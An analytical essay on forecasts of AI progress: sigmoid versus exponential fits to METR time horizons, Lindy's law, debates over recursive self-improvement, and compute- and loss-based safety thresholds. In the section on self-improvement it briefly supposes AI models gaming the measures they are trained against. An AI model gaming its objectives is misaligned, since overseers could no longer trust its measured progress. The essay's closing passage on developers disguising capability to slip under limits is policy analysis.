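Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes rather than in the logarithms of the horizons, and this choice matters a great deal. Missing GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10% adds 300. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons over nine months were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. On an ordinary chart these look like a straight line, which resembles the middle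 of a sigmoid. But the rise from 56 to 173 minutes in 268 days also fits an exponential that doubles every five and a half months, somewhat faster than METR's long-run trend.

The sigmoid's squared error, computed in minutes, was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted its curve to logarithms, and that they could only score the curves on the data used to fit them.

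They also proposed a reason for expecting a plateau. In their account, overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid. They proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which k sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, x is time and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Each factor grows at a rate of about 1 until its inflection point and then hardly at all. The product's growth rate is the sum of these rates, so it roughly equals the number of technologies that have not yet flattened. With three technologies it is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then almost 0. On a noisy chart this could look exponential until the last technology flattens.

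In that simple case growth slows each time a technology matures, so the doubling time should lengthen, but METR found that doublings came faster after 2023. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data handles this better because it treats base models and reasoning as separate technologies, with reasoning adding nothing before 2024. They estimated an inflection point in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. They argued that only another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep progress exponential, and left it to others to judge whether one was likely.

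The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and it said explicitly that it was not making a rigorous forecast of its own. Astral Codex Ten nonetheless put it first in a list of curves that people expected to flatten too soon, ahead of the UN and the IEA. That is harsh given the disclaimer, though the paper's conclusion does describe the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear". METR agrees with part of the argument about fragility. It says it did not fit a sigmoid because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings, which is equally a reason to distrust a ceiling of 200 minutes.

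### What METR measured next

The ceiling was already in doubt before the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier. The uncertainty interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that measurement alone did not refute the ceiling. The measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 came close to refuting it. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR estimated that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In early March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the figure to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for the corrected figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, all of it above the ceiling.

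By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set that included much longer tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as about a work week, but 27 hours is less than three and a half working days.

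| Forecast or measurement | 50% time horizon in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues | About 3 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10.5 hours |
| Cotra's forecast in January 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile, 15 to 40) |
| Measurement in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The result is about eight times the sigmoid's ceiling and more than twice what METR's original trend implied. Cotra, who works at METR, had written in March that her January forecast already looked much too conservative. The January forecast turned out to be about right, so in March she was a little too confident in the new trend.

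*METR Time Horizons* forecast a milder slowdown. Its best guess was that growth would return during 2026 or 2027 to the older pace of one doubling every seven months, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the compute budget and could no longer grow quickly from a small base. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, but the forecast extends through 2027.

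Whether these numbers show a plateau depends on the starting point. Going from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is almost five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, which could suggest that progress had begun to level off. But the 12-hour figure comes from the old tasks and has an interval spanning more than a tenfold range, while the 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks.

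### How the tasks affect the trend

METR had already changed its tasks once, in January 2026, and its estimates shifted substantially as a result. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

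On the January scale, GPT-5 alone exceeds the sigmoid's 200-minute ceiling. If the ceiling rises by 55%, as GPT-5's figure did, it becomes 310 minutes. The conclusion still holds on the new scale, but only narrowly if judged by the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, which is 318 minutes.

Human timings are the weakest part of the data. METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In a research note that March, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. METR also found an odd weakness in the curve it fits for each model. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a better result than its actual one, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable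 curves cut recent horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the tasks with public solutions reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. They fitted a curve that could take any rising shape to results from 26 models on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly because of models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons lie in the flat stretch.

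They did not challenge the exponential growth. The method estimates horizons without using models' release dates, so it does not build in the growth. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original chart. That suggests the trend reflects something real, even if "hours" is a loose name for the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on the same kind of ability scale, so steady growth in its points and exponential growth in METR's hours are much the same observation.

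Their finding makes a plateau in AI abilities harder to identify, because nobody knows how difficulty varies among tasks longer than about 30 hours. If it rises steeply there, time horizons will appear to stall while models improve as fast as ever. If it stays flat over another range of task lengths, horizons will jump even if models improve only a little.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested a different weakness by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger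 people, which could alter the doubling time.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models, using a stricter test than Ge and colleagues did. For each of its four measures, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and scored them on how well they predicted the later ones. On the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. But none of the eight curves was a sigmoid, and only two could have shown a slowdown, so the test is good evidence that progress accelerated but much weaker evidence that it won't plateau.

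### Work that a program cannot check

Most of the tasks behind these trends have answers that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's November update added some tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on the tasks that are hard to score, so their lower ability there is not a plateau.

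The clean tasks may also overstate how well models do on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the charts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from capability scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

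Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. If that 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach four or five hours by September, still more than twenty times OpenAI's figure. Another part may come from requests that no one could fulfil. If 15% of real requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection himself.

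His evidence seriously challenges the idea that one can hand a model a 27-hour job and leave it unsupervised. It is weaker evidence that abilities are levelling off, because it covers four months at one company, and people tend to give better models harder work. The faster trend that Epoch AI found comes from programming and mathematics, so it too may not apply to other kinds of work.

### One speed-up or several

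METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI abilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

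nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that each company doubled its pace only once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were too poor to have caused OpenAI's doubling in 2024. If the frontier as a whole had sped up twice, it would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Anthropic's doubling came about a year after OpenAI's, and Anthropic then took over the lead.

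The 2024 case shows that a laboratory can double its pace without much help from AI researchers, but not that Anthropic did so in 2025, when its agents were far better. METR saw evidence that could help settle whether it did, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

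The two accounts lead to different expectations for a plateau. If nostalgebraist is right, the recent pace comes largely from one technique that each company can adopt only once. This is close to Ge and colleagues' view that growth lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving. Anthropic's scores should then keep rising along their present straight line until reinforcement learning matures. If METR is right, the line should steepen again during 2027 as stronger models take over more of the research.

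## How much does a record of failed ceilings prove?

Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic's line will steepen in 2027 or stay straight until reinforcement learning matures, so many people rely on history instead. Experts said that life expectancy would not pass 65, that solar installations would level off and that good text for training AI would run out before 2026. They were wrong each time, so the people now warning of limits to AI are probably wrong too.

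The record of failed ceilings is a stronger argument if there is a reason for the failures. Dublin in 1928, the engineers who expected optical chip printing to fail at 1,000 nanometres, and Epoch AI's data forecasters in 2022 all worked out what known methods could deliver. People who know a field well can see its obstacles in detail, but they can't see solutions that nobody has invented yet. Their estimates should therefore tend to be too low, and people who know today's AI methods well should make the same mistake. This version of the argument requires only that experts guess low more often than high, not that every past ceiling broke.

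### Nobody has a fair count

To find out how often predicted ceilings fail, someone would have to collect them without looking at how they turned out. Nobody has done this. People compiled the existing lists to make a point about ceilings that broke, and Oeppen and Vaupel's average of five years before a ceiling was broken left out the ones still standing. Ceilings that hold get little attention. For example, no code has beaten Shannon's 1948 limit for a noisy channel, and few people outside engineering have heard of it.

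A ceiling also fails as soon as somebody passes it, but it can never be confirmed unless it rests on a proof. Ryder's ceiling of 85.6 years for women would have counted as unbroken in 2002 and as broken by 2010. A fair tally would have to set a period in advance, say ten years, and count how many ceilings lasted that long. By that test, Ryder's ceiling held and the 1990 cap on life expectancy at age 50 failed.

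The closest thing to a fair count covers forecasts of AI progress, few of which were about ceilings. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander counted six milestones that had arrived before the experts' median date and six that were late. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, Alexander counted nine early and none late.

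That second result is weaker evidence of pessimism than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, which had not arrived when Alexander did the grading, so no milestone could have been late yet. ChatGPT is better evidence, because it came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the experts had put between four and ten years away.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a later sample of predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025, once that date had passed.

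| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

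Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. Their forecasts of AI ability were close, with two benchmarks about right, two too low and one too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports similar results for an older set of questions. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus showed no overall bias, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute.

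Single cases can make the experts look much worse. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. But a striking miss has the same weakness as a single broken ceiling, because people remember it for being wrong. The counted samples support a tendency to underestimate what AI can do, but a much smaller one than the famous stories suggest.

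### Promises that slipped

Experts have also predicted breakthroughs too early. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Alexander cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that people always predict transformative AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast.

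Energy researchers tell the same joke about fusion power. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, fitted a curve to estimates from 45 publications. By their account, researchers put fusion 19.3 years away thirty years earlier, 28.3 years away twenty years earlier, 27.8 years away ten years earlier, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. These forecasts imply the first fusion electricity in roughly 2012, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The first date passed without a fusion power station, but the predicted date has stayed at roughly 2040 since about 2012.

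Takeda and colleagues concluded that the joke was wrong and that progress was accelerating, but their sample supports this only weakly. They say they could not search systematically, and about a dozen of the 45 entries simply retell the joke, which they counted as forecasts of 30, 40 or 50 years. Fusion companies are more hopeful than the researchers. More than half of the 53 private firms in a 2025 industry survey expected to supply power to the grid in the early 2030s (Jones, 2025, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*).

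So a sceptic can argue from history as easily as an optimist can, by starting from Simon instead of Dublin. The two records are compatible, because Dublin was wrong about a quantity that had been rising for decades, while Simon was wrong about an ability that no machine yet had at all. Today's AI resembles Dublin's case in areas with a measured trend, such as time horizons or pretraining loss. A prediction that AI will soon improve itself without human help is closer to Simon's.

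### What an unreliable alarm tells a listener

Suppose the broken ceilings are a fair sample after all, and experts announce nearby limits almost all the time. Take periods of two years, and suppose a limit is near in 10% of them. Experts raise the alarm in 80% of the periods when a limit is near and in 70% of those when none is. In a hundred periods, they sound the alarm in 8 of the 10 with a limit and in 63 of the 90 without one. That makes 71 alarms, of which 8 are correct, so

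P(limit near | alarm) = 8/71 ≈ 11%

The alarm has raised the probability of a nearby limit from 10% to about 11%, even though 63 of the 71 alarms were false. A listener who counts the false alarms may wrongly conclude that the next alarm means the limit is far away. The record would show that only if experts announced limits less often when one is near than when none is, and nobody has suggested that they do.

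| How experts behave | Alarm when a limit is near | Alarm when none is | Chance of a near limit after an alarm | Chance after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly always alarmed | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| Alarm unrelated to limits | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Selective | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |

Nobody has measured which row describes AI experts, and there is no reason to treat them as one group. Marcus's 2022 essay relied mainly on the general point that a fitted curve can stop holding. The reports of November 2024 came from people who had seen disappointing results from expensive training runs, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did stay nearly flat for another year. Someone judging a new warning should look at how past warnings based on the same kind of evidence turned out, since they may have been right far more often than warnings in general.

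Each period that passes without a limit suggests that limits are rarer than we assumed, and so lowers the 10% we started with. But that evidence comes from the trend's survival, and it would be just as strong if no expert had ever predicted a limit.

### Lindy's law

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend should use Lindy's law and expect the process to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. An eruption within the hour is likely if the sign shows ten minutes, but if it shows 100,000 years, arriving in the final hour before an eruption would be an astonishing coincidence.

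The arithmetic assumes that we come upon the process at a random moment in its life. If it is a years old and will end within t years, it has already used up more than a/(a + t) of its life. The chance of arriving that late is

P(ends within t years) = t/(a + t)

For the ten-minute geyser, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. For the other it is about one in 900 million. Setting t equal to a gives 50%, so the median remaining life equals the present age. (The median is the right reading of Alexander's "on average", since under this formula the mean is infinite.)

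Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But he also says that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape, and by most measurements AI progress changed shape in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Counting from 2024 raises the chance to 2/(2 + 2), or 50%.

| Trend dated from | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
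| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
| Late 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |
| February 2026, the steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.8 years | 71% |

These answers are consistent because they concern different trends. The present fast pace may well have an even chance of changing by the end of 2028, while AI's general improvement has a much better chance of lasting. The formula also doesn't predict whether the pace will increase or decrease. The pace increased at the 2024 break and could increase again at the next one.

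Alexander offers the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. The rule gives a woman of 80 an even chance of reaching 160. By 2002, record life expectancy had been rising in a straight line for 162 years, so the rule gave a chance of under 10% that the line would bend within 17 years, yet the record rose noticeably more slowly over that period. Anyone who looked at the causes could see that wealthy countries had nearly used up the gains from preventing early deaths.

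*Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) helps show when Lindy's law applies. In sixty years around fusion research, Turchi, a physicist, kept hearing that a reactor was as far away as the programmes were old. It was 10 years away when they were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20. He describes this as a problem in which elapsed time is the only time scale, which is what the law assumes. People also used to joke that electric rocket engines would always be 30 years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Turchi, who works for a fusion company, thinks quick and frequent tests helped those engineers by giving them another measure of progress. Fusion experiments have been too large and expensive for such testing.

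AI progress depends on processes with known time scales, such as building a power station. If recent trends continued, training runs would outgrow the world's stock of AI chips by about 2031. Lindy's law puts the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within five years at 5/12, or 42%. The limit on chips makes it close to certain that this growth will end in that time, so a forecaster should use the chip calculation instead. No comparable calculation exists for the supply of new ideas, so Lindy's law is more useful there.

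### Who has to state a model?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will never reach some dangerous level. If they understand the process, he wants to see their model, including its figures for data centres and better algorithms, and an account of where existing forecasts went wrong. If they don't, he wants to know why they aren't using Lindy's law.

His own rule also puts a burden of proof on people who expect the trend to last a long time. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years but only a 33% chance (7/21) of lasting another fourteen. Someone can rely on this default to predict that AI will reach a level two years away on the present trend, but anyone confident that the trend will run to 2040 is claiming much more than the default supports and needs a model as much as any sceptic does.

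A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten asked the optimists to compare their predictions with the many that failed in the past, and to explain why the same blind spots could not occur with AI. Another replied that AI, unlike fusion, has already advanced through a visible series of steps, so sceptics must explain why the series should stop. That is a fair answer for measured abilities, but it gives weaker support to the prediction that the series will lead to machines that run the whole research process.

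Williams describes a different default, in which a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability because extraordinary events are rare. This doesn't really conflict with Lindy's law, which concerns whether a trend continues. One can accept that the trend will probably continue for two years and still doubt that society will be unrecognisable by then. Williams leans towards the sceptics on speed and scale, but grants that none of their arguments is decisive.

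Some forecasters of continued progress have met the demand for a stated model. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, with a model behind it, in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* later found that METR's 80% time horizon for coding had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the group's original graph, which contained an error. Because the group had written the model down, outsiders could see both the error and the shortfall. A stated model can still be wrong, as with the one behind the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026, whose ceiling METR's measurements overtook within weeks.

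### Naam's argument about self-improvement

Ramez Naam is a harder sceptic to dismiss because he correctly predicted cheap solar power in 2011, when official forecasts showed installations staying flat. His record on AI is more mixed. In an earlier essay arguing against a sudden leap to superintelligence, he used the difficulty of protein folding as an example, but by 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the structures of most proteins well.

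Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that recursive self-improvement, the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects progress to remain very fast by the standards of other technologies.

In a simplified model, one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield another r times as large, which yields a third r² times as large as the first, and so on. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback adds only 11% to 25% to what people would have achieved without it. At r = 1 each improvement is as large as the last, and above 1 each is larger.

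Naam's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's figures about its own staff. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he reports that token use per researcher at the company rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Since 124-fold is almost seven doublings, each doubling of token use came with about 7% more experiments. He also argues that running many agents in parallel mostly gets answers sooner and does much less to make harder problems solvable. The experiment count is a rough measure, though, because it misses any improvement in researchers' choice of experiments and depends on how many chips they have.

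Others have reached similar conclusions. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential, because adding agents also adds waste and repetition. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to Noah Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that an explosion requires the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first doubling of ability took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. But if every cycle takes at least four months because a training run does, ability can still double three times a year, an eightfold increase, without an explosion.

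The most direct reply disputes the strength of the loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the feedback could outrun the diminishing returns. But the paper measures research effort by the number of human researchers. Laboratories' compute for experiments has also grown enormously, so headcount understates the growth in effort and makes the returns look better than they were.

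Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the pretraining data experiments with Han, thinks sceptics are extrapolating from a stage that is about to end. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI advances this fast wherever it can practise against checkable answers, and that AI research is such a field. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that pretraining loss is already such a measure, and that researchers can devise others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu has a point about loss, since GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities.

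Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration, which now looks wrong. In November, METR assessed Anthropic and found that the pace of progress had almost doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Garicano and Imas, who share Naam's doubts about an explosion, also accept that progress has sped up. There are reasons to be cautious about the 80% estimate. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which came out in the same month that the company planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

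Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't settle the dispute with Naam. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI help raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8. A weak loop can produce a large gain once, when a laboratory first gets agents good enough to use. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would have to keep raising the pace with each new model, without a matching rise in spending on chips and staff. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". He has published a list of measurements to watch and said what would change his mind.

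## What should safety planning assume about limits?

Naam can publish his list of measurements and wait for the results, but officials and company safety teams usually have to act before anyone knows whether a limit is near, because a law, a monitoring system or a staff of trained inspectors takes years to put in place. They therefore need to weigh how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

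### Prepare or wait

Suppose that preparing for more capable AI costs 1 unit, and that being unprepared when more capable AI arrives costs 20.

| | Progress continues | Progress stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 |

If p is the chance that progress continues, waiting has an expected loss of 20p and preparing has a loss of 1, so preparing has the smaller loss when p is more than 5%. A planner who is 90% sure that AI is about to stall should still prepare, because the expected loss from waiting would be 2. Sceptics and optimists about AI progress can therefore both support preparing, even if their forecasts differ widely.

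The 20 is itself an average. Continued progress might do no harm in nine cases out of ten and cost 200 in the tenth.

The example overstates the case for preparation, since it assumes that preparing always works and that a false alarm wastes only money. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Around 450 of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and the episode damaged trust in later vaccination campaigns. Planners who prepare for AI that never arrives could also have their next warning ignored, or leave behind rules that burden harmless products.

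Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm, and q the share of the harm that preparation actually prevents. Preparing now costs 1 + (1 − p)F + 20p(1 − q) on average. That is less than the 20p for waiting when

p > (1 + F) / (20q + F)

| Share of harm prevented (q) | Extra cost of a false alarm (F) | Preparing pays when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 100% | 3 | 17% |
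| 50% | 3 | 31% |
| 20% | 3 | 57% |

Under Lindy's law, the seven-year-old scaling trend had a 78% chance of lasting two more years, and the faster trend since 2024 had a 50% chance. A 78% chance exceeds the threshold in every row of the table, and a 50% chance exceeds all but the last. Preparing for the right thing therefore matters more than whether the chance of continued progress is 50% or 78%.

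A planner could also watch for a year and prepare only if progress continues, which has probability p. Suppose this late start prevents only half the harm. If progress continues, the planner loses 1 from preparing and 10 from the remaining harm, so the average loss is 11p. Preparing at once, with a loss of 1, is still better if p is above about 9%.

Governments usually start late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. At the recent pace, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years of lawmaking.

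The 5% figure applies only to steps with a downside of 1. A step with a downside of 10, such as stopping all frontier training for a year, is worth taking only if p is above 50%, even if it works perfectly. It makes sense to take the steps with small downsides now and to decide in advance what evidence would justify those with large ones.

### Rules that count training operations

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Regulators like using an operation count because a developer can calculate it before training begins and nobody has to agree on what the model can do.

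But a fixed number of operations produces a better model every year. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, reaching a given score with text collections and training recipes from 2025 took about 1/44 of the compute needed with those from 2019. If that carried over to large models, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would now need about 2 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

Better methods may already have undermined a higher threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations. If the reported figures include every stage the law counts, some of the most capable models fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

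In "Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance" (2025), Toby Ord examined a further problem. The EU counts toward its threshold the computation developers use to improve a model before release, including reinforcement learning, but not the computation the model uses to answer customers. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a customer then pays for a hundred times as much reasoning on each question, the customer gets a more capable system, but the model stays under the threshold.

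Ord argued that heavy spending on the computing used to produce answers would change other plans too. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than those people, so they would spread slowly. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that define it, would also need many chips to get its full ability. Planners would therefore gain less from guarding weights and more from knowing who has the chips.

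A laboratory can also use the extra reasoning for training. It lets a model think for a long time about a problem, trains the next model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved similarly in 2017, by searching through possible moves and then training itself to predict the result of the search. Ord thought the effects of this kind of training were harder to predict, and that it could amount to a form of recursive self-improvement. The training happens inside the company, so outsiders might see nothing until a product appears.

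The place where a limit falls therefore changes the plan.

| Limit on | Developers would probably turn to | Consequence for planners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, or pretraining in general | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Rules about training compute miss more of the progress |
| The size of one training run | More runs and more copies of each model | Rivals catch up, so more developers have the same abilities |
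| Chips and power | Methods that need fewer operations | Control over who gets chips matters more |
| Investors' money | Smaller and cheaper models | Companies may cut their safety staff |

The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it as systemic risks, based on what they can do and how many people use them. Compute thresholds still make sense as an easy way to decide which models to examine first, as long as regulators don't treat a low compute count as proof of safety.

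### Limits that developers set on purpose

In the post that disclosed OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that laboratories use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A METR researcher quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thought loss was a much better basis for these limits than compute, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from getting more out of each operation. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on limits.

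Pachocki's reason is that safety research has fallen behind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

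凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most basic is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

His next objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the measured loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude versions of this by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. They are less sure about changes with a legitimate purpose. A company might have good reasons to predict several tokens at once or change its tokenizer, but its losses would then no longer be comparable.

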